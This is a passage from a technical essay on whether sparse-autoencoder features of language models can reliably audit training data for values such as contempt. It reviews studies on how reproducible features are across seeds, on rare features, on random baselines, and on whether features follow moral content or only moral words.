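### Using these checks on features

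Most of these checks take little computation to apply to features if the auditor has the corpus. For bootstrapping, the auditor resamples the documents' stored feature scores, without any retraining, to get a range for the figure in a claim such as "the contempt feature fires on 4% of forum posts". The auditor should resample whole forums or websites rather than single posts, because posts by the same user are not independent evidence. Antoniak and Mimno's bootstrap produced new vectors from each sample, but this one keeps the features fixed, so its range leaves out any uncertainty about the features themselves.

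Control corpora are nearly as easy to make. If contempt seems to rise between two years, the auditor can shuffle the dates among the documents many times and see how large a rise appears by chance. Shuffling won't show whether the rise came from a change in the mix of sources, so the auditor still needs to compare the years within each source. For a claim about prejudice towards particular groups, the auditor could swap the groups' names at random across documents and run the model again. After the swap, no name appears in worse contexts than another on average, so any remaining difference would probably come from how the model processes the names.

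The prompts, labels and thresholds that an auditor uses to pick features play the same role as word lists do for embeddings. Mahran and Simbeck relied on one set of 665 prompts. A careful auditor would have different people write several sets, and would check whether other features with similar labels lead to the same conclusion. The lesson from the analogies also applies to labelling. The auditor should let the labelling model return "no common concept" for a set of texts, and should report how many features they looked through, because someone who searches 34 million features for one that suggests prejudice will probably find it.

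Attitudes such as contempt are harder to check against external data, because censuses don't record them. The best substitute is probably a random sample of documents labeled by human readers, who would need to record whether each writer endorses an attitude or only reports it.

The rules need more changes when the auditor has only the model. Bootstrapping the training data would mean pretraining the model again for every sample, and even 20 runs on trillions of tokens would be far too expensive. This is feasible for small models. Mahran and Simbeck could retrain theirs on 20 resamples of their 37 novels, each leaving out about 13, and see whether gender, family and marriage still cluster. The developer of a large model could train small models on different samples of its corpus, although they may lack features that the large one has. The developer could also estimate the effect of removing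 particular documents, as researchers have done for bias in embeddings. Outsiders can retrain the sparse autoencoder from new seeds, but this tests only the dictionary. Because they have only one model trained on one corpus, they can't tell whether a feature would have appeared if the developer had collected slightly different documents.

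## Whether features are reproducible and better than random ones

The argument for filtering assumes that features are reproducible properties of the model. Topic models and word embeddings can change from run to run, and SAEs might too, since their training also starts from random numbers. To test this, researchers have trained several SAEs on the same activations and counted how many features reappear. They have also built SAEs with random parts to see how much of a good score depends on learning.

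### Matching two dictionaries

An SAE's features are in no particular order, so feature 12 in one dictionary may correspond to feature 9,407 in another. Researchers compare features by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They then match the features of the two dictionaries one-to-one so that the sum of the cosines is as large as possible.

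Suppose feature A1 has a cosine of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.8 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Pairing A1 with its closest partner, B1, leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.0. The other pairing totals 1.6, so it is better. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure, finds the pairing with the highest total without trying them all.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched the features of each pair of SAEs twice, first by their encoder vectors, which determine when a feature fires, and then by their decoder vectors, which the SAE adds up to rebuild the activation. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings paired it with the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so chance can't explain such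 a match. But a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so two shared features need not be identical.

### How many features reappear

With dictionaries of about 131,000 features, two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B from different random seeds shared only 30% of their features. On a much smaller model, Pythia 160M, two SAEs with dictionaries of about 32,000 features shared 42%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of an average dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight. The overlap was smaller for larger dictionaries and grew with longer training.

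Features without a close match in the other dictionary often had convincing labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it fired. The feature it was paired with in the other dictionary fired on fragments of longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. Labels tended to score higher for features that more runs shared, but a high score doesn't guarantee that another run would find the same feature.

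Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report higher agreement in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. Using a TopK SAE, which keeps only the K largest weights, on language-model activations, they found an average cosine of 0.80 across all matched pairs. This result is more compatible with the lower figures than it seems, because a high average can include many poor matches. If 70% of pairs had a cosine of 0.98 and the rest 0.38, the average would be 0.80, but 30% of features would have no real counterpart. They also found that agreement depended on how often a feature fires.

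They support their case with a theorem that any two SAEs trained on varied enough data must learn the same dictionary, apart from order and scale, if they meet two conditions. Each SAE must rebuild every activation exactly from K features, and no two different sets of K weights can produce the same activation. Real SAEs don't meet the first condition, since they leave part of the activation unexplained.

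### A plane without fixed axes

A feature may also fail to reappear because the second SAE represents the same information with different vectors. Suppose a model represents a character's wealth and family rank as a point in a plane, with wealth on the horizontal axis and rank on the vertical one. Suppose also that the text contains every mixture of the two. One SAE might learn the three vectors (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Another might learn their opposites, (−1, 0), (0.5, −0.87) and (0.5, 0.87).

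Either set can represent any point in the plane with at most two positive weights. For a rich character of middling birth at (3, 0), the first SAE gives (1, 0) a weight of 3. The second gives a weight of 3 to both (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), and the vertical parts cancel. No vector in one set has a cosine above 0.5 with any vector in the other, so the two SAEs share no features, although both have recovered the plane. An auditor using the first SAE would report a feature for wealth, while one using the second would report separate features for rich nobles and rich commoners, and might conclude that the model has no general concept of wealth.

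*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different random seeds found the other 80 almost every time, but a typical feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs.

They then trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with 16,384 features each. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Features were more reproducible than in Paulo and Belrose's study, but the SAEs were smaller and the test compared only decoder vectors. The unstable features clustered in much the same region of activation space across seeds. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one SAE recognised them about as well in another.

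This supports the explanation, but the region was far larger than a plane. By the researchers' measure, it had roughly 450 to 500 of the whole space's 768 dimensions (59–65%). Even a random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of an average vector's squared length, so some overlap between seeds is guaranteed. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

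### How much the unstable features matter

Gerasimov and colleagues also measured how much the SAE depends on its unstable features. They deleted four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features fire less often. Deleting the unstable features still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than deleting the stable ones. Many unstable features responded to spelling or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% for stable features.

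This is reassuring for someone studying how GPT-2 works in general, but less so for an auditor, because the damage is averaged over ordinary text. A feature for an attitude that appears in one document in 100,000 would barely affect that average, however well it picked out the attitude. The labels are better evidence, since they suggest that most unstable features have little to do with values.

### Attempts to make features more stable

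In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, more training reduced the share of unstable features at first, but the share levelled off at about 8%, even with ten billion tokens.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B, trained on smaller amounts of data, with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The data here are the activations used to train the SAE, not the text used to train the language model. For one common type of SAE, only 2% of features matched the reference after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. With the smallest amount of data, the reconstructions were already close to the reference's, even though few features matched.

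Independent runs might agree even less, because the runs that Ghosh and colleagues compare seem to have started from the same random vectors. In two of the three matched pairs they print, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely otherwise. Paulo and Belrose point out a similar problem in another group's research, which matched features across the layers of Gemma 2 using SAEs that all had the same seed.

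Stability also depends on the type of SAE. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, SAEs with the older penalty on the size of the weights had almost no unstable features, though they rebuilt activations less accurately than TopK SAEs. The example of wealth and rank suggests a reason. The first SAE reaches (3, 0) with a total weight of 3, and the second needs 6. If most characters lay near that point, a penalty on total weight would favour the first dictionary, while a TopK SAE that may use two features would do equally well with either.

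Another method penalises large weights in the SAE's encoder and decoder. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, used it to raise the share of live features that reappeared across three seeds from under 2% to about 35% on a small Pythia model. But the penalty killed about 90% of the features, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in the dictionary they examined most closely. The number of shared features therefore rose from at most 330 to roughly 600. Much of the percentage increase came from removing features that didn't recur, and an auditor would need to know whether any of those concerned the values in question.

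### The features ranked most important

An auditor with a million features might start with those the model relies on most. The usual way to find them is to rank features by how much worse the model's predictions become when each is set to zero. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in many models this ranking puts the least reproducible features at the top. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 top-ranked features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

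They traced this to massive activations, which are enormous values in a few entries of the activation vector on a few tokens, often the first in a text. These values help steer the model's attention and carry little information about what the text says. They are so large that 70–99.9% of the variation in a middle layer can lie along one direction. A TopK SAE can reconstruct this direction from many sets of features that point partly along it and partly elsewhere, as long as the other parts cancel. Each training seed produces a different set. Setting one of these features to zero stops the other parts from cancelling, which damages the model's predictions and makes the feature look important.

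Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that reappeared rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Leaving out the few features in an existing dictionary that point along that direction worked about as well. Neither method made the whole dictionary stable, since the share of all features that reappeared stayed between 44% and 68%.

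These results are compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable features matter little, because their test deleted random groups of features, while the problem with massive activations mainly affects the 150 or so top-ranked features. The problem also doesn't affect every model. The two Gemma models that Delisle and Tan tested had reproducible top features from the start. An auditor who picks features by their labels would mostly avoid the problem.

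Massive activations can also make an SAE look more complete than it is. One set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B accounted for 99.96% of the variance in the activations but missed a third of the variance outside the dominant direction.

### Why rare features go missing

Agreement between runs doesn't show that the features are right, because two SAEs can make the same mistake. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers test accuracy on artificial data whose true features they chose themselves.

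In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 of them to make each artificial activation. They set four types of SAE to the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three types recovered almost none.

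In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Each of the four types accounted for about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three each recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

In this test, an SAE can reconstruct so much with so few correct features because some features appear far more often than others. The most common 8% account for about 55% of all appearances, and the rarer half for less than 1%, so an SAE that ignored the rarer half would hardly increase its training loss. The artificial features appeared independently of one another, unlike real concepts, but Korznikov and colleagues saw a similar gap between reconstruction and feature recovery on a benchmark with correlated features.

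Studies of real data support this. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposed specialised SAEs because ordinary ones represent rare concepts poorly. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), a study of image models, looked for a feature that matched birds with purple underparts. None of the four images retrieved with the chosen feature showed such a bird.

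Many of the values that worry developers are rare in the same way. Suppose a corpus of ten billion documents includes 100,000 that endorse cruelty to the weak, which may be enough to affect a model trained on it. If documents average 1,000 tokens, an SAE trained on 500 million tokens is trained on about 500,000 documents, and these would include only about five of the 100,000. The SAE would probably reconstruct their activations from features for more common topics, such as politics, illness and insults. An auditor would then find no feature for cruelty to the weak, even though the model's training data endorsed it many times.

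A developer who suspects that the training data contains a certain kind of text could train the SAE on a sample with extra texts of that kind. But they would have to know which kind to add, and the main attraction of SAEs is that they can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for.

Better training methods may reduce the problem. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) explain that ordinary training learns rare features slowly because a feature's vector improves mainly when the feature is active. They correct each update for how often the feature appears, and prove that the SAE then learns rare and common features at the same rate when it is near the right answer. On artificial data, their method found rare features with few misses or false alarms. On Gemma 2 2B, it detected concepts with a single feature better than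 the standard SAEs they tested. The method still can't learn about kinds of text missing from the SAE's training sample.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

For real models, researchers usually judge an SAE by indirect tests, such as whether its features have accurate labels. Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE would do on these tests if it could learn only part of what it normally learns. They trained three restricted versions:

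- With a frozen decoder, the dictionary vectors are random and never change. Only the encoder, which decides when each feature fires, can learn.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the dictionary vectors can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- With a frozen encoder, each feature responds to a random direction in the activations. The SAE can learn only how strong that response must be before the feature fires, and what the feature adds to the reconstruction.

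They compared these with fully trained SAEs on three tests besides reconstruction. For interpretability, they scored each feature's label on how well it predicted which of 100 passages activated the feature. For probing, they used a simple classifier to recognise a concept, such as a positive review, from the single most useful feature. For editing, they changed feature values to alter one fact in the model's output but not others, for example to make it place Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French.

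On interpretability, the best restricted version scored 0.87 and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. The corresponding scores were 0.69 and 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on editing. Random guessing would score 0.5 on the first two tests. However, no single restricted version did this well on all three tests, as the results for one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B show.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
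|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across two models and three layers, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at probing in 21 of the comparisons and at editing in 20. Training improves SAEs, but by less than their good scores suggest.

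The restrictions are also looser than the word "random" implies. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a concept at right angles to that direction. Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which lowers that maximum to about 0.31. Editing still scored 0.68 and probing 0.64. More importantly for an audit, both versions with a restricted decoder can still learn when each feature should fire, and an auditor who counts documents uses only that information. The frozen encoder is therefore the fairest comparison, and it did clearly worse, with only about 30% of its features having interpretability scores above 0.7.

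A large dictionary also raises probing scores, because the test picks the best feature and, among more than 70,000, some will match a concept by chance. An auditor who searches a large dictionary for a contempt feature could find a chance match in the same way. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

### Features of a model that has learned nothing

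Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They replaced all the weights in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of similar size, then trained SAEs on the activations and labelled the features in the usual way. In the larger models, the labels scored about as well as those for the trained model.

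A random network can produce such features because the text it processes already has structure. Every time the word "slave" appears, the network starts from the same vector for it, and some trace of that vector remains in later layers. An SAE can learn a feature for this trace, and the label "the word slave" will then predict very well when the feature fires. When Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector at every appearance, the label scores fell to about chance.

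The features themselves did differ, in that those from random networks mostly fired on one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. A feature that fires on a single word may still help an auditor find documents, but a text search would find the same ones. Such a feature is not evidence of what the model learned, because random networks also produce them without having learned from any text.

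Comparing repeated SAE training runs can help distinguish a trained model from a random one when label scores can't. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the labels could still score highly, but the large group of features that were stable across runs almost disappeared.

### What an audit can still claim

An auditor can defend claims about features that reappear in SAEs trained from different seeds. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE for Gemma 2 2B in about 12 hours on one graphics processor, so training ten would take about five days. If a feature for contempt appears in all ten, and neither the frozen versions nor a randomised copy of the model yields one that fits as well, the auditor can say that the model's activations distinguish passages expressing contempt from others, and that this result doesn't depend on the seed.

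If only a subspace reappears, the auditor can use the whole subspace instead of choosing one of its axes. In the example of wealth and rank, the auditor would collect passages that people have marked for wealth and train a probe on each passage's position in the plane. Either SAE would lead to the same probe, because both recover the same positions.

These experiments don't support treating a dictionary as a list of the model's concepts. A count of forty features for cruelty and three for mercy could change with the seed or the size of the dictionary. A missing feature is even weaker evidence about the model's concepts, particularly when the value is rare.

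Features that change from one training run to another can still be useful to a developer who has the corpus and can read the text that activates them. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, each new seed produced features that earlier seeds had missed, and some of these had accurate labels, so pooling several runs would give the developer more features to check against the corpus.

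## Whether features follow moral content or moral words

A feature can be a poor guide to values even if it reappears in every training run and its label predicts when it fires. A feature labelled "moral wrongdoing" that fires on sermons, court reports and arguments about ethics may respond to what people do in those texts, or only to words such as "wrong" and "morally". An audit needs a feature that responds to the actions, because cruel texts often contain no moral vocabulary and texts that condemn cruelty use a lot of it.

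### Pairs that differ in a few words

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) describes an experiment designed to tell these cases apart. It starts from prompts like "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a language model might continue with "justified" or "wrong". This prompt concerns a moral matter, calls for a judgement of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". If a feature fires on it but not on a sentence about the weather, any of these properties could be the reason.

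They wrote pairs of short phrases, one better and one worse, that differ in one to three tokens. Some pairs involve morality, some involve other norms, and some involve no judgment of anyone's conduct.

| Kind of pair | Pairs kept | Example (better / worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground |
| Prudence | 37 | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip |
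| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party |
| Aesthetics | 24 | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | 24 | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
| Descriptive | 40 | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought |

Five annotators rated 242 candidate pairs without knowing which kind each pair was meant to be. The researchers kept the 227 pairs for which at least four annotators chose the intended version as better and identified the intended kind of standard. Annotators also rated how far the difference within each pair was a moral one, on a scale from 0 to 3. The moral pairs averaged 2.8, and the pairs about other norms averaged 0.2. Before running any model on these pairs, the researchers wrote down their hypotheses and how they would interpret each possible result, which the studies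 of Austen's novels did not do.

The pair about the crying child produces four main prompts. Each opens with one sentence that calls a sunny day good and another that calls a flat tyre bad, so that the model is likely to continue with a verdict. The next sentence begins "Comforting a crying child at the playground" or "Mocking a crying child at the playground" and breaks off after "is morally" or just "is". For each prompt, the researchers add up the probabilities of 14 approving next words, such as "acceptable", and subtract those of 14 disapproving ones. If the result is 0.5 for comforting and −0.3 for mocking, the gap in favour of comforting is 0.8.

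They also record how strongly each feature fires on the prompt's last token. A feature that follows moral content should fire on the crying-child prompt with either ending, and hardly at all on the harvest prompt. A feature that follows the word "morally" should fire on "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" and stop firing on the crying-child prompt without that word.

The researchers ran the pairs through 14 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They tested features in 14 dictionaries, which belong to only seven of those models.

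### What the features followed

Liga and colleagues first looked for moral features using an older set of prompts. They kept the features that reacted more strongly to a switch from better to worse in moral pairs than in neutral pairs, leaving 37 to 222 features per dictionary. But the moral prompts ended in "is morally", while most of the neutral ones ended in phrases like "is typically". When the researchers swapped the last words, the activation of 91 such features in a dictionary for Llama 3.2 1B followed those words.

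| Prompts | Mean activation, original ending | Mean activation, exchanged ending |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 (now "typically") |
| Neutral | 0.001 | 0.096 (now "morally") |

The new pairs gave the same result in all 14 dictionaries. The chosen features were 70–99% as active on descriptive phrases ending in "morally" as on moral phrases with the same ending. Removing the word from the moral phrases cut activation to 1–33% of its previous level. In the ten dictionaries from deeper layers, activation was typically 79% of that level when "ethically" replaced "morally", 50% with "socially" and 31% with "logically". Putting "Morally speaking" at the start of the sentence instead gave 18%, barely more than the 16% with no such word anywhere. These features mostly detect a word, and only when it appears at the position where the researchers read the activation.

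The usual labelling procedure might not reveal this, because "morally" appears mainly in discussions of morals in ordinary text. A label such as "moral evaluation" would therefore fit the passages that activate the feature most strongly and predict its activation on new passages well, but it would fail on a cruel joke.

However, the search method is partly to blame. When Liga and colleagues compared the older moral prompts with prompts about other norms that also ended in "morally", they found smaller sets of features. In 11 of the 14 dictionaries, these features fired on descriptive phrases at 9–40% of their level on moral ones. So dictionaries do contain features that respond more strongly to moral content, and comparing more closely matched prompts helps to find them. In nearly every dictionary, removing these smaller sets had no measurable effect on the model's verdicts.

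A further search, on the new pairs, found features for words like "stealing" and "torture", a few for abstract ideas such as injustice, and many for function words and punctuation. In four of the ten dictionaries tested, removing these features reduced the model's preference for the better version of a moral pair by 5–10% when the prompt did not include the word "morally", and affected other pairs less. The researchers chose the features using half of the pairs and measured the effect on the other half, so the result isn't due to picking features that happened to suit the test pairs.

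The experiment also differs from an audit in where it measures feature activations. An auditor would usually take a feature's highest activation anywhere in a document, as Jiang and colleagues did. Such an audit would count a feature that activates on "mocking" but is inactive by the end of the sentence, while this experiment could miss it. The results are therefore strong evidence against picking moral features by a loose comparison, but weaker evidence about what a whole dictionary can detect.

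### How much of the difference the dictionaries capture

For each pair, Liga and colleagues also measured how much of the change from one version to the other survives in the SAE's reconstruction. Let d be the difference between the activations for the two versions, and d̂ the difference between their reconstructions. The measure is

R² = 1 − ‖d − d̂‖² / ‖d‖²

An R² of 1 means that the reconstructions preserve the difference exactly, and an R² of 0 means that they do no better than two identical reconstructions would. If d is (1, 0) and d̂ is (0.5, 0.5), R² is 0.5. If d̂ is instead (0.5, 1), R² is −0.25, because the error is larger than the difference itself.

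With "morally" in the prompt, average R² was below zero in 13 of the 14 dictionaries and 0.38 in the other. Without the word, it ranged from 0.10 to 0.49. The dictionaries reconstructed individual prompts fairly well, but "comforting" and "mocking" change only a small part of the activation at the end of a long, otherwise identical prompt. An SAE can lose most of that part and still have a low training loss. A dictionary that explains 85% of the variance may therefore fail to capture the difference between kindness and cruelty to a child, even though a developer who reads that figure might reasonably expect it to.

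### Features or probes

The models' answers show that they had the missing information. Liga and colleagues gave the models each phrase followed by "is a matter of", and compared the probabilities of words for the five standards, such as "ethics" and "manners". When shown five example sentences first, the models gave the highest probability to the annotators' standard for 81–92% of prompts. Without the examples, they did so for 54–76%. Random guessing would match the annotators 20% of the time.

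Even when the prompt didn't ask which standard applied, a linear probe identified it from the activations with a typical accuracy of 91%. The probe might have relied on topics, since moral pairs mention children and theft more often than they mention hedges. The researchers therefore wrote 35 "twins", most of which change only who bears the consequence. For example, driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt is a moral matter, while forgetting your own is mostly imprudent. A probe trained on the main pairs to separate moral matters from other norms gave the moral twin the higher score about 90% of the time.

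These results favour probes when the auditor can name the concept. A probe can use any part of the activation, including what the SAE fails to reconstruct. But the comparison is uneven, because the probe combined many dimensions, while the feature test averaged activations over sets of features chosen in advance. Liga and colleagues don't report a classifier trained on all of a dictionary's features, which might have done much better than the averages.

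If a probe's moral examples all end in "morally" and its neutral ones in "typically", it will learn to detect the ending instead of the moral content, just as the search for features did. The probe's advantage is that the auditor chooses the examples and can correct them. The auditor can use SAEs to find a concept, as Peng and colleagues recommend, and then write matched pairs to train and test a probe for it.

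Even an accurate probe of this kind wouldn't measure values, because comforting a child and mocking one are both moral matters. The study came closer with another direction, computed from the average difference between the better and worse versions. Adding it to the activations made the models' verdicts more favorable on moral phrases, other normative phrases and descriptive phrases. In each model, ten attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) also contributed about as much to verdicts on theft as to verdicts on bad manners or poor reasoning. A feature for wrongdoing might therefore also fire on rudeness or shoddy work.

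This direction reflects how the model rates the conduct, but an audit has to identify how the writer judges it. The model may rate "mocking a crying child" as equally bad in a bully's boast and in a teacher's complaint. None of the pairs tested this, because no writer in them takes a position.

### Moral directions before and after post-training

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, report a more hopeful result. They used Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, they collected about 200 one-sentence scenarios, most written by a language model and checked by people. They collected a similar number about breaches of ordinary social norms as a control. To get the direction for care, they subtracted the average activation for the social-norm scenarios from the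 average for the care scenarios and scaled the result to length 1.

They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled. A post's score is the dot product of its last activation with the direction, so a post with activation (2.5, 4) scores 2.5 along (1, 0). The study covers seven base models, which have had only pretraining, and the seven versions that their developers trained further to follow instructions. In every base model, for each foundation, posts about it scored higher on average than non-moral posts in at least one layer. The separation ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations.

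The separation is evidence of structure learned in pretraining, but it is too small for filtering. In a typical base model, a random post about authority scores higher than a random non-moral post about 61% of the time, and a random post about loyalty does so 56% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of non-moral posts would catch only about 19% of posts about authority. These figures are probably somewhat high, because Yu and colleagues used the same posts to choose the best layer for each model and foundation and to measure the separation. In a third of the layers of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the moral posts scored lower than the others, when they should have scored higher.

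The directions were already present after pretraining, and later training changed them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of layers with reversed scores fell from 33% to 4%, and the separation for care grew by 0.35 standard deviations. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the separation shrank for all five foundations. The base and chat versions of each model share the same pretraining, so an auditor who looked only at the chat versions could mistake an effect of later training for a difference between corpora. The auditor should use the base model where the developer has released it.

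Yu and colleagues also found the ten SAE features closest to each direction and had GPT-5.1 label them using web documents. For care, the labels included physical suffering and early childhood development. For authority, they included government regulation, "mentions of government and national leaders" and the founding of institutions. Most of these labels describe subjects rather than attitudes.

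However, adding the features' directions to the model's activations did change its answers to a morality questionnaire. For 17 of 20 combinations of model and foundation, ten features moved the answers more than the foundation's own direction did. The features can therefore influence what a model says about morals, but this doesn't show that they fire on texts whose writers hold those morals, because adding a direction that only represents suffering could also make the model rate care more highly.

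### Whether the two studies conflict

Much of the difference between the two studies' results comes from their controls. Yu and colleagues found features linked to moral concerns by looking along directions that separate moral scenarios from breaches of convention, with both kinds of scenario in the same format. Liga and colleagues found features that mostly detect a word by comparing moral prompts with neutral ones that ended differently. When they compared moral prompts with prompts about other norms in the same format, they too found features that responded more strongly to moral content.

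The social-norm control scenarios rule out a feature that responds to any broken rule. They have the same format as the moral scenarios and a similar length (about 12 words, against 13 to 15), but the two sets aren't matched word for word. Scenarios about care presumably mention pain and victims more often, so a direction for care could partly be a direction for such words. In that case, the choice of scenarios would affect the result much as the choice of seed words does in a study of word embeddings.

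The pairs by Liga and colleagues differ in only a few tokens, appear with and without "morally", and cover four kinds of norm besides morality. Their main weakness is that the moral pairs still differ in topic from the others. The seatbelt twins address this problem for the probe but not for the SAE features. Yu and colleagues instead tested their directions on posts that people wrote for their own reasons, which is the kind of text an auditor will deal with.

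The two studies agree on the central finding that a model's activations distinguish moral matters from other norms, and Liga and colleagues write that their results are compatible with the earlier ones. Neither study shows that this distinction would pick out morally objectionable documents in a corpus.

### Predicting, controlling and rewriting

*The Culture Within* (2026) examines features when a model has to take a position. The prompts named a country, and some also stated a true or false norm for it. The researchers looked for a few SAE features that explain why a model resists a false norm, and found them only in a Qwen model.

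The feature they describe was active on 60% of the prompts with a contradictory norm, 19% of those with a true norm and 0.2% of those with no cultural information. When the norm was false, the feature was active on 89% of the answers that resisted it and 37% of those that did not. When the norm was true, it was active on 65% of the answers that departed from it and 17% of those that followed it. The feature therefore seems to track disagreement with the stated norm, whether that norm is true or false, which makes it closer to a feature for endorsement than any described above. But it concerns the model's own answer, and changing it affected the answers much less than its success at predicting them would suggest.

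The feature's accuracy also depends on how common disagreement is. The reported rates imply that under a false norm, about two-thirds of its activations came when the model resisted the norm. Under a true norm, which the model followed about 97% of the time, only about one in eight came when the model departed from it. A feature for contempt would have the same problem in a corpus where contempt is rare, even if it did well on a balanced test.

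Rewriting text is another way to find out what a feature follows. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used it on features that help distinguish AI-written text from human writing. A Google Gemini model rewrote documents targeting one feature, and the researchers measured how far that feature's activation moved towards zero. It moved 24% of the way for a feature labelled as firing on words of significance or clarity, such as "important", and 16% for one labelled as firing on opening quotation marks before quoted speech. It moved only 9% for a feature about introductory phrases, while the other active features changed by 26%.

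Such small changes may mean that the labels are incomplete or that the rewrites altered too little. An auditor could sharpen the test by asking people to rewrite each passage twice, once removing the insulting words but keeping the contempt, and once removing the contempt but keeping the words.

### A test for mention, use and implication

Slurs are a good way to test whether a feature follows moral content or moral words, because they are easy to identify but are weak evidence of the writer's attitude. A judge may have to quote a slur to explain why a landlord broke the law, and a neighbour may express contempt for the same tenants in polite words. The test needs passages that express contempt and passages that don't, each with and without slurs.

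| | Slur present | Slur absent |
|---|---|---|
| Writer expresses contempt | A neighbour's post calls the new tenants by the slur | A neighbour's post says that "people like that" ruin every building |
| Writer expresses no contempt | A court ruling quotes the slur as evidence against the landlord | A court ruling says that the landlord used a racial insult |

Suppose a feature's average activations are 9 and 1 in the top row, and 8 and 0 in the bottom row. The effect of the word is the left column's average minus the right's, or 8.5 − 0.5 = 8. The effect of contempt is the top row's average minus the bottom's, or 5 − 4 = 1. This feature detects the slur, even though a labelling model given only the passages that activate it most strongly might well label it "contempt for minorities".

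In the current table, the contemptuous texts are all posts and the others are all rulings, so a feature that seems to track contempt might only be tracking genre. Each genre should therefore include all four combinations. For example, a tenant can quote the slur in a post to complain about it, and some judges have written contemptuous rulings. The passages should also include slurs that members of the group use among themselves without contempt, and quotations that the writer agrees with, so that a feature can't pass just by responding to quotation marks.

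Sentence order also matters, because in models of this kind the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. If two passages are identical up to and including the slur, every feature has the same value at the slur in both, even if one writer then condemns the word and the other repeats it with relish. An auditor who records only a feature's highest activation will get the same value for both passages whenever the peak falls on the slur. Half the passages should therefore put the condemnation before the quotation and half after it, and the auditor should measure the features at the end of each passage as well as at the peak.

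About 100 sets of passages would be enough for a first attempt. Five readers who don't know the purpose of the test could mark whether each writer expresses contempt, and the auditor would keep the passages on which at least four agree. The decisive comparison is between a passage that expresses contempt politely and one that quotes a slur to condemn it, because a search for the slur always ranks the second as more contemptuous. If a feature ranks them correctly in 80 of 100 sets, its true success rate is probably between about 71% and 87%. The auditor should also test a probe and a language model's direct judgement on the same passages, because a feature that does worse than both should not be used in a filter.

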